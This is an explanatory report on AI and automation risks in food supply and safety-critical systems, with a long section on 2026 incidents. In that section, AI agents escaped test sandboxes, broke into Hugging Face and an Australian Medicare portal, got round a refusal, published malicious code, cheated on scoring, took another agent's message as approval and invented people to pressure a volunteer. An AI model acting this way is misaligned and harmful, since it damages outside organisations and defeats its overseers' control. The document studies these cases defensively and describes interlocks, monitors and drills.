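Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, another copy of the same model. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic blames blind spots that the two shared, which one would expect since they were the same model.

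Human supervisors did more to prevent trouble. The shopkeeper had no access to a payment system, so a person had to check each purchase. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large amount of onions months in advance, both models were ready to agree before another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shop still needed a lot of human help to stack shelves and get the models out of bad deals.

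The customers were unusual because many of them tried to trick the shopkeeper for fun. But a supplier negotiating with a supermarket's AI buyer would have a strong financial reason to look for the same weaknesses.

### Attacks that stopped food moving

Cyberattacks, rather than automated decisions, caused the best-known outages at large food companies. In 2021, ransomware hit JBS, the world's largest meat processor. SciTechDaily notes that plants stopped work even though the animals, staff and buildings were there, and that some Australian farmers overrode the systems. In 2025, an attack on the American distributor United Natural Foods interrupted deliveries to shops. Attacks on Marks and Spencer and Co-op in Britain the same year cost the two companies up to £440 million, according to ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*. That sum includes losses outside the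 food trade, since Marks and Spencer also sells clothes.

Food and Ag-ISAC recorded 295 ransomware attacks on food and agriculture in 2025. The group says this was a 29% rise, which implies about 229 attacks in 2024. It recorded 227 in the first seven months of 2026, up from 140 in the same months of 2025.

The totals don't show how many attacks stopped any food from reaching customers. They also aren't evidence of a campaign against the food supply, because Food and Ag-ISAC says most attackers look for any company with a weak spot.

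In these attacks, criminals disabled ordinary business software, and companies that relied on it could not work normally. The attacks show that the companies depended on their software and that some had lost their manual fallback, meaning a procedure, with trained staff, for running an operation without its automated system. Because none of the attacks involved an error by AI, they do not show how often an AI system would order the wrong food or release a bad batch. A faulty AI system that had to be switched off would leave a company in a similar position, but one that kept running and made plausible mistakes could do harm for longer before anyone noticed.

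### Freezers set to 50°C

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration systems in French supermarkets and set them to 50°C. At one shop near Bordeaux, the attack probably began at about 11 p.m. Nobody noticed until 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the stock room flooded. The heat in the cold room had set off the sprinklers. The head of the Intermarché chain estimated losses across the country at tens of millions of euros in a single day.

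Abasto's *FBI Warns of Supermarket Freezer Hacks, Urges 8 Fixes* reports that the cyberattack on refrigeration systems affected about 700 of France's roughly 10,000 supermarkets, a figure the finance minister gave to parliament. Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* gives the same number for food distribution centres and an early estimate of 500 for shops, so the exact number of sites affected is uncertain.

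The attackers did not need to break into each chain separately, because many shops used controllers from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss and had connected them to the internet so that technicians could adjust them remotely. Danfoss said the attackers targeted old models that no longer received security updates. Security researchers had found flaws in a related product two months earlier, but the fix apparently didn't cover the older versions.

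Kevin Tellier, an engineer at a French security company, told reporters that a 15-year-old could have carried out the attack. He said that companies manage refrigeration centrally to cut costs, which creates single points of failure. Some of the equipment is also slow to repair because a technician has to visit every device with a USB stick.

At the start of November, a second wave hit more than 115 shops in six countries, according to Abasto. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) puts the number of countries at nine or more. A shop manager in Sweden found the freezers set to 50°C and couldn't reset them, so the staff threw out all the frozen food.

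Attackers also changed the temperature controls at three sites run by France's national blood service, but alarms alerted the staff in time and the service lost no blood. One success doesn't prove that alarms are enough, but the contrast with the flooded stock room suggests that the outcome depends heavily on whether a warning reaches somebody who can act on it at night.

On 5 November, five US agencies warned that attackers were targeting refrigeration systems around the world. Their first recommendation, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026), is to take controllers off the public internet. The agencies also warned that an attacker could stop staff from seeing the real temperature. An alarm that relies on the same controller as the freezer might then not sound, so a cheap separate thermometer with its own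 alarm could be more useful than another screen connected to the main system.

The United States may already have had such an attack. Freezers failed at several shops on American military bases in August, and MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems* says that the Defense Department is treating the failures as suspected hacking. Nobody has publicly established the cause.

Some owners reacted quickly to the attacks. According to figures cited in Infosecurity Magazine, the number of exposed controllers of the types involved had fallen by 53% by 5 November, leaving nearly half still reachable.

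AI played no reported part in these attacks, but the same controllers would carry out an AI system's decisions if it managed refrigeration. Companies already use these controllers to save energy. If an AI system set temperatures to reduce the electricity bill, a bad choice could affect every shop in a chain at once. It might also be harder to spot than an attack, because a fridge at 9°C instead of 4°C doesn't set off the sprinklers. Customers might then eat the food inside.

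### Food that exists but can't be sold

Food can also become unsellable while it is still in perfect condition. According to SciTechDaily, nobody can release, insure or legally distribute a shipment that digital systems can't validate, even if it is already loaded onto a lorry.

Software that blocks food shipments without records often makes sense because it may protect customers. The records show whether a chicken spent last night in a warm lorry, or whether a batch of biscuits contains an ingredient missing from the label, which no one can tell by looking. But the software wastes safe food when an outage has locked or corrupted the records, because the company can't prove the food is safe.

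SciTechDaily describes how such an outage might develop. Release codes fail, so lorries have to wait. Within days, the computer's stock records no longer match what is on the shelves. After about 72 hours, staff have to take over by hand, but the paper forms are gone and the staff haven't been trained. The article presents this as a stress test, so the 72 hours shouldn't be read as a measurement from a real outage.

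Staff can do a lot by hand if the company has prepared for it. They can read a thermometer that isn't connected to the controller and move food to a cold store that still works. They can write down deliveries on paper, repeat last week's order by telephone and sell from a printed price list. But they can't tell from the food itself whether a batch has been recalled or has passed a laboratory test, so they need a recent copy of the records that they can read without the failed system.

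They also need enough people. Suppose a warehouse ships 2,000 pallets a day, and an employee needs three minutes to check a pallet against a printed list and sign it out. Checking them all would take 100 hours, or 13 people on eight-hour shifts. If only four employees know the procedure, they can release 640 pallets a day, about a third of the total. Someone would have to decide in advance that infant formula and fresh milk go out before tinned food.

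Keeping staff able to ship food without software costs money every year but helps only in an emergency, so a company under pressure to cut costs may stop doing it. SciTechDaily calls for trained staff and regular drills. For a drill, a warehouse could switch off the software that releases its shipments for a quiet morning and work from paper, to find out how many pallets its staff can move that way.

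## AI agents that exceeded their authority on real systems

As far as anyone knows, people carried out the attacks on supermarket freezers. But in 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute describing their own mistakes, and outsiders have checked only parts of these accounts.

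### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. Each task asked an agent to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They were not allowed to use the internet, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents used this service to get onto the internet and to leave each other messages. The tests ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

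Many agents searched for the answers instead of solving the tasks, which led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for its messaging platform. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents later gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

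Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. But some had read online that the scoring program also checked how an agent found its answer, so they spent days trying to get round this. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, and the break-in didn't improve their scores.

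Some agents refused to take part. Another recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task and paused. It continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. Requiring approval offers little protection if agents accept it from each other.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. Staff rebuilt it, which erased the message board, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know how significant the board was. By 8 July, the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible.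 OpenAI's own security alert came three days later.

OpenAI then locked away the main model involved, delayed training runs and isolated its sandboxes more strictly. It also began monitoring the written reasoning of its most capable models in tests that involve tools. Staff are supposed to pause the work after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

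### A question about Medicare spending

The agent that entered an Australian government portal in June had been asked only to find information about medical spending, whereas OpenAI had asked the earlier agents to break into something. It requested data from a statistics service run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* says that the portal refused and the agent found a way round the restriction.

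Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes a later email in which OpenAI told the Australian authorities that the agent had read some of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

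An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government health portal on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old runs, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister complained about the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

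The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review but kept its findings secret. One recommendation was to consider making developers report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The prime minister called the breach minor, and HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

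### Exercises that reached real organisations

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude had been told to find a secret by breaking into a fictional target, and that everything was a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the internet connection open.

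Three different models were involved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems. Its written reasoning had acknowledged that publishing the code would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
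- An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first evidence. It promised to monitor test records more closely and to check its partners more strictly. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

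*Incident Report*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven AI models. AISI, which tests advanced models for the government, had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

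In some runs, faulty instructions made it appear that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also exceeded their limits in runs where they had everything they needed to complete the task. AISI now plans to restrict internet access more tightly, use monitoring that can block an action during a test, and check that each task can be solved as intended.

Anthropic's review found about one break-in per 23,500 runs, while AISI's found unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12. Mythos 5 took part in 43 of AISI's runs and accounted for nine of the ten with unsanctioned actions. AISI's runs were not independent, though, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Neither rate can be used to predict how an agent would behave in an ordinary job. But even at Anthropic's lower rate, an organisation with 100 runs a day could expect a break-in about every eight months.

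### How long it took to notice

| | First known break-in or attempt | Operator noticed | Delay | How the operator found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days | Alert about unusual use of credentials |
| Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | Review of old runs |
| Anthropic's tests | April | 23 July | About three months | Review of old runs |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days | Alert about unusual outgoing data |

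OpenAI and Anthropic found the Medicare breach and the three company break-ins only because they went back through old records. Neither the Australian agency nor the first two companies Anthropic reached had noticed anything. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard developers look. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That total doesn't show how many affected outside organisations or did any harm.

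Public knowledge of these incidents also depends on what developers choose to publish. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI replied that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims, and not all of the cases were successful attacks. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says the lawsuit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside research groups study its internal systems, though it can withhold some material.

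### Poor security or a harder problem

Many of these failures look like ordinary carelessness. Anthropic didn't check that its tests were offline, AISI had no monitoring designed for its exercise, and OpenAI restarted its tests before it understood what had gone wrong. Chaos Labs' blog post *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* argues that misconduct is likely when testers give hacking agents internet access and rely on written instructions to contain them. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as people intend).

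OpenAI's follow-up tests give this explanation some support. When it repeated the hacking exercise with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell, with the largest reduction being more than 100-fold. That suggests good practice can prevent most such behaviour, at least in the situations OpenAI tested.

Others think the incidents are an early sign of a problem that security measures will not solve. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it may be the last warning. The agents escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI had tested, using previously unknown flaws, and escaped again after it was repaired. OpenAI also found that agents had tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as a training run that contributed to the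 main model went on, and that the training had reinforced this behavior. If training rewards agents for finding gaps, more capable agents will probably find gaps that their operators have missed.

Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they kept going. Some had written that their actions were probably unauthorised, and the Medicare agent treated a refusal as an obstacle to get round. Agents can behave this way without a hostile aim. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The behaviour at OpenAI was stranger, because some agents set aside their own tasks to collect access and credentials for the group.

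Good security is worth having under either explanation, but people disagree about whether it will be enough as models improve. The best evidence would be what happens after operators fix the obvious faults. One early case gives mixed evidence. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI strengthened its security, another agent escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes instead of days, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened.

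METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### What carries over to weapons, laboratories and food

None of these agents controlled a weapon, a laboratory robot or a freezer. All of them were being tested or trained without some of the usual safeguards, and most had been told to hack something. An agent that orders lettuce has no such instructions, so we can't tell from these incidents how often it would break into another system.

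Ordinary faults are also easy to blame on AI. When computer failures hit Microsoft, a large bank and the US aviation regulator in November, the US homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the companies and officials traced the failures to a capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

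The Medicare case is the most relevant because the agent's goal was ordinary. A warehouse agent that has to ship on time may find that the release software has blocked a lorry, and a laboratory agent may find that it isn't allowed to use an ingredient it needs. Either might look for another system that can lift the restriction, particularly if its training rewarded finishing tasks regardless of how. There is no public record of this happening in a warehouse or laboratory, so for now the risk is an inference from agents that did something similar on websites and servers.

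OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents got out through a service they needed for their work. Many military systems are also not connected to the internet, which should make such a breach harder. However, a weapon system that receives maps, intelligence or software updates from outside has similar links, and its designers would need to check what an agent could reach through each of them.

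Delays would also matter more. The attack on French freezers ruined food within hours, while OpenAI took eight days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for responding to alerts is a large improvement for a research company, but the Patriot battery destroyed the Tornado within three minutes of misclassifying it. An agent with access to such a weapon would need permission limits that take effect before anyone reads an alert.

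## Engineered limits that do not rely on a supervisor's attention

A lift can't move while its doors are open, whether or not anyone is watching. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the lift as an example of an interlock, a mechanism that prevents two states from occurring at the same time. An interlock can be as simple as a switch in the motor's power supply, which still works if the lift's software fails or is hacked.

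In Hawley's account of the American F/A-18 shot down in 2003, the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher that became "ready" fired. An interlock could have kept launchers from becoming ready in that mode unless the crew took another deliberate step. But that step would delay firing in a real missile attack, when crews have very little time.

### A cold store with its own thermostat

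Many dangers depend on something measurable, such as temperature. An independent safety controller measures one such quantity and has one response to it. It needs its own sensor, wiring and power supply so that it keeps working when the main system fails or is attacked.

Suppose a supermarket chain lets an AI system adjust its freezers to save electricity. The freezers normally run at −18°C, and the food has to stay below −12°C. An electrician adds a mechanical thermostat that overrides the main controller if the temperature rises to −14°C, cutting power to the defrost heater and starting the compressor. The thermostat has no network connection, so attackers like those who set French freezers to 50°C could not change it remotely.

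A thermostat can't repair a broken compressor, so the shop needs a separate alarm that phones someone. If a broken freezer warms by 3°C an hour and staff need 90 minutes to arrive and move the food, the alarm has to sound at −16.5°C. That is only 1.5°C above normal, so a routine defrost might set it off. A shop whose night staff could move the food in 30 minutes could set the alarm at −13.5°C and would have far fewer false alarms.

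### A simple controller that takes over from a complex one

A collision can become unavoidable while a machine is still some distance from the obstacle. For example, a robot that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs v²/(2 × 2) metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. If it is 1 metre from a wall, it can stop in time only if v is at most 2 metres per second. At 3 metres per second, no command can prevent the crash. If the safety system takes a tenth of a second to react, the highest safe speed falls to about 1.8 metres per second.

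Engineers use boundaries of this kind in the Simplex design, which has three parts:

1. A complex controller, often an AI model, runs the machine in normal conditions.
2. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the machine is still in a state from which the backup could recover.
3. A simple backup controller takes over when the machine reaches the edge of that region.

Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, which means checking a machine's commands while it runs and overriding the unsafe ones. Its main attraction is that engineers need to prove the safety of only the monitor and the backup, which is much easier than proving that an AI model is safe. Commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*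 (2026) adds that no testing before use can guarantee that a learning system will behave only in ways its designers anticipated.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the design on two real machines. In the first, a small neural network balanced a pole on a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an index that was 0 when the pole was balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup could recover. When a push carried the pole past that edge, the backup took over and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. Without this gap between the two thresholds, control might have switched rapidly back and forth.

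The second machine was a rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor. As obstacles came closer, the backup capped the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second, then capped it at 1, and then stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the backup sent a stop command within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the neural network's speed commands. The backup slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover still finished the course.

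These results are encouraging, but they come from two small machines in a laboratory. A full guarantee for the pole would also require the monitor to predict the pole's next position, because one bad command could push it past recovery between two checks. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time and because the problem never arose in their tests. The EU and Italian research programmes paid for part of the work, and three of the seven researchers are affiliated with the company that makes the software separating the two controllers. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) also found that a Simplex design maintained safety when they deliberately introduced faults, in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*.

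Engineered limits have a longer record in fighter aircraft. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control, rolls it level and pulls it up. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him three times over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

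The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from F-16 maker Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, and a count of saves leaves out any crashes it failed to prevent. But the pilot in the Arizona case was unconscious and couldn't have saved himself, so that case is strong evidence that such a safeguard can work without anyone's attention. The Navy will begin fitting the system to two of its own types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

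Other safeguards act so rarely that their record proves little. More than 2,500 aircraft have Garmin's Autoland, which can land a plane in an emergency. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use outside tests, a successful one. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 100 uses, engineers need about 300 uses in a row without a failure. For most safeguards, they can reach that number only by triggering the safeguard on purpose.

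### Checking a laboratory robot's commands

A laboratory can apply fixed limits before a robot moves at all. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework from several Chinese research institutes and a company, sets out the following steps:

1. The AI system requests an operation and records its reasons.
2. The laboratory's software reserves the equipment and records its current state.
3. A simulation runs the whole operation, because a mixture can overheat halfway through and still end at a safe temperature.
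4. A small, separate program called the safety kernel compares the simulation with fixed limits, such as maximum temperatures, forbidden combinations of chemicals and areas that a robot arm must not enter.
5. If the operation passes, the robots carry it out. They stop if the measurements differ too much from the simulation.
6. The software confirms the result before it releases the equipment.

In one example, an AI system proposes adding all of a catalyst at once to finish a reaction quickly. The simulation predicts that the temperature would spike to 300°C, more than the reactor can handle, so the kernel rejects the command. The AI system then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the kernel accepts. The evidence for the framework is mainly theory and an analysis of existing laboratory systems, which is weaker than a trial that counted accidents with and without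 the framework.

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check that Google's researchers tested on real equipment. Every set of commands from an AI agent had to pass a simulation first. The agent once tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulation rejected the move. The agent then switched to seven tips.

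The simulation missed a different fault. The agent was supposed to halve the strength of a dye at each step, but most of the dyes weakened by a factor of only about 1.4 or 1.5. The agent blamed poor mixing. A person who watched the video found that the tips were at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye had settled, and that some were pressing against the floor. The simulation tracked volumes and positions but did not model how dye settles. The missed fault did almost no harm because these tests used only dye and water.

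### A weapon with a boundary and a clock

Armies could limit where and when an autonomous drone can detonate its warhead. Before launch, a commander would load a boundary and a deadline into a controller that the targeting software cannot change. This controller would supply power to the warhead's fuse only while the drone was inside the boundary and before the deadline.

The boundary needs a safety margin. If disarming takes five seconds, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 140 metres before it is disarmed. If its estimated position may also be off by 100 metres, the controller has to start disarming it about 240 metres before the boundary.

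Jamming makes it harder to keep a drone's attacks within a geographic boundary. A drone that loses satellite navigation estimates its position less accurately, and a cautious design would disarm it once the possible error grew too large. An enemy could then disarm the drone with a jammer, and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous drones. An army that keeps the drone armed anyway accepts that the drone may attack outside the boundary. No engineering solution removes this trade-off, although better navigation makes it less severe.

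Most runtime checks for vehicles are about avoiding collisions and staying on the road, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The framework adds checks for forbidden areas and for whether a vehicle has enough budget left to finish its mission. This suggests that designers can turn some broader instructions into checkable limits.

### Limits on rate and access

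A rate limit reduces what Scharre calls damage potential. If warehouse software can release no more than 50 pallets an hour and staff need eight hours to notice a contaminated batch, at most 400 bad pallets can leave. Halving either the hourly limit or the time staff take to notice would halve that number. The number of missiles on a launcher sets a similar limit, as does the spending cap that stopped panic buying in the beer game.

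Least access means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. An agent that forecasts demand for lettuce must read sales records, but it doesn't need to control the freezers or change its own permissions. In the rover experiment, the neural network's side had internet access but could not send commands directly to the motors, and the side that controlled the motors had no internet access.

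Permissions can also expire. OpenAI took eight days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face, and credentials that lasted an hour might have cut off some of the agents much sooner. Short-lived credentials would help less if the agents could renew them or steal new ones. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests asking whether the limits on an organisation's agents actually constrain them, which OpenAI's ban on internet access did not do.

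### Codes and two-person rules

The best-known limits on access protect nuclear weapons. Many American nuclear weapons have electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming them without a code. The people who guard a weapon receive the code only with an authorised order, and too many wrong attempts disable the weapon. The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The unstable pilot in Sagan's research could turn on both arming switches because they were in the same cockpit.

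These rules protect well against one rogue or confused person, but less well against false information, because a warning that convinces one officer may convince the other too. If Petrov had had a colleague with the same screen and orders, the colleague's agreement would have added little.

People may also weaken a lock they find inconvenient. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had once set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the lock could not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

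A laboratory could require two people to approve any change to its robots' limits, one from the research team and one from the safety office. A second AI agent shouldn't count as the second person, because agents may accept each other's approval, as one did during the Hugging Face break-in.

### How much protection a second safeguard adds

Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 100 demands. If a second one is equally reliable and completely independent, both fail together once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 demands. Real safeguards often share a power supply, a software fault or a technician who adjusted both wrongly. If p is each safeguard's failure rate and b is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is approximately

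b × p + ((1 − b) × p)².

With p = 0.01 and b = 10%, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 900 demands. The pair therefore fails about eleven times as often as it would if the two safeguards failed independently. A third safeguard of the same kind would barely help, because the shared failures would still disable all three once in 1,000 demands.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both safeguards fail |
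|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 demands |
| 10% | about 1 in 900 |
| 50% | about 1 in 200 |
| 80% | about 1 in 125 |

The lower rows are more realistic for an AI system checked by a copy of itself. If the system makes a dangerous proposal once in 100 tasks and its copy has the same blind spot in half of those cases, the copy approves a dangerous proposal in about one task in 200. A company that assumed the two fail independently would expect one in 10,000.

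Nobody has measured the true share for AI systems that guard weapons or laboratories, but researchers have measured it for language models that grade other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges to which n correlated ones are equivalent:

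n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21).

Ten judges with this correlation are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. They would never be equivalent to more than five, however many a company added. If two safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands had the same correlation, both would fail on the same demand about once in 460.

Copies of one model probably share more errors than different models do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so the problem may grow as models improve. Choosing a different kind of AI doesn't necessarily solve it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes made by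 a specialised type of AI judge.

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with ordinary software. According to *GURU* (2026), their main common-cause concern in digital controls is a fault that exists in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or types of sensor, because duplicate computers remain vulnerable to the same design fault. A mechanical thermostat is a good check on an AI system partly because the two share no software or training data. Engineers still have to look for other things the two systems share. In the rover experiment, both controllers depended on the same laser scanner and ran on the same chip, so a fault in the scanner or the chip could have disabled both controllers.

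### Stopping, and carrying on by hand

A shut-off switch is useful only if the machine has a safe state to go to. A rover can stop where it is, but an aircraft can't, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it fly in a safe circle. Switching off a freezer is also a problem, because its contents slowly thaw. Before a laboratory gives its robots a stop button, it has to decide what will happen to a half-finished culture when someone presses the button.

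Cutting off AI agents' access is more reliable than asking them to stop. The Homeland Security Newswire opinion article *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which staff order the agents to stop, then check that they are doing nothing and can no longer reach any system. It also recommends that organisations test agents in groups, since an agent that behaves well alone may act differently when others can send it messages.

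Staff should run the shutdown drill while the agents are busy, and check server records instead of asking the agents whether they have stopped. They should also look for copies of the agents and scheduled tasks that might restart later. SANS suggests asking how long it would take to replace every password and access key, and when the organisation last actually did so. If an agent has stolen some of these credentials, the organisation can't shut it out any faster than it can replace them.

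A manual fallback keeps essential work going after a shutdown. Like the food warehouse described earlier, a laboratory needs clear priorities (such as keeping dangerous samples cold), usable records, trained staff on every shift and regular drills.

Training people once is not enough. If a warehouse trains 20 people and 30% of them leave each year, about seven remain after three years, and those seven will have forgotten some of what they learned. Drills reveal these gaps while the automated system can still take over again. They also give staff some of the practice that Bainbridge recommended for operators. Air-defence crews, too, can take over from a computer only if they have practised identifying aircraft themselves.

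### False stops and upkeep

Suppose a laboratory's robots carry out 5,000 commands a day and the checking software wrongly blocks 0.2% of them, or ten a day. If each false stop takes 15 minutes to clear, the laboratory loses two and a half hours a day. If only one command in 100,000 is dangerous, there will be 200 false stops for every real one. Staff who have overridden 200 false stops will probably override the next stop too, even if it is real.

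Because of this problem, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, then set the system to act later than an alert pilot would. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Lifts can tolerate more false alarms because passengers can usually take the stairs if the doors reopen for no reason.

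Wider safety margins generally cause more false stops. Nesti and colleagues kept the margins at the rover's sides small because larger ones would have stopped it too often in a corridor two metres wide. Simplex designs can also intervene too often. If the proof that the backup works covers only a small range of conditions, the backup will take over in many situations that the AI system could have handled safely. Jäger and colleagues tried to reduce these unnecessary takeovers.

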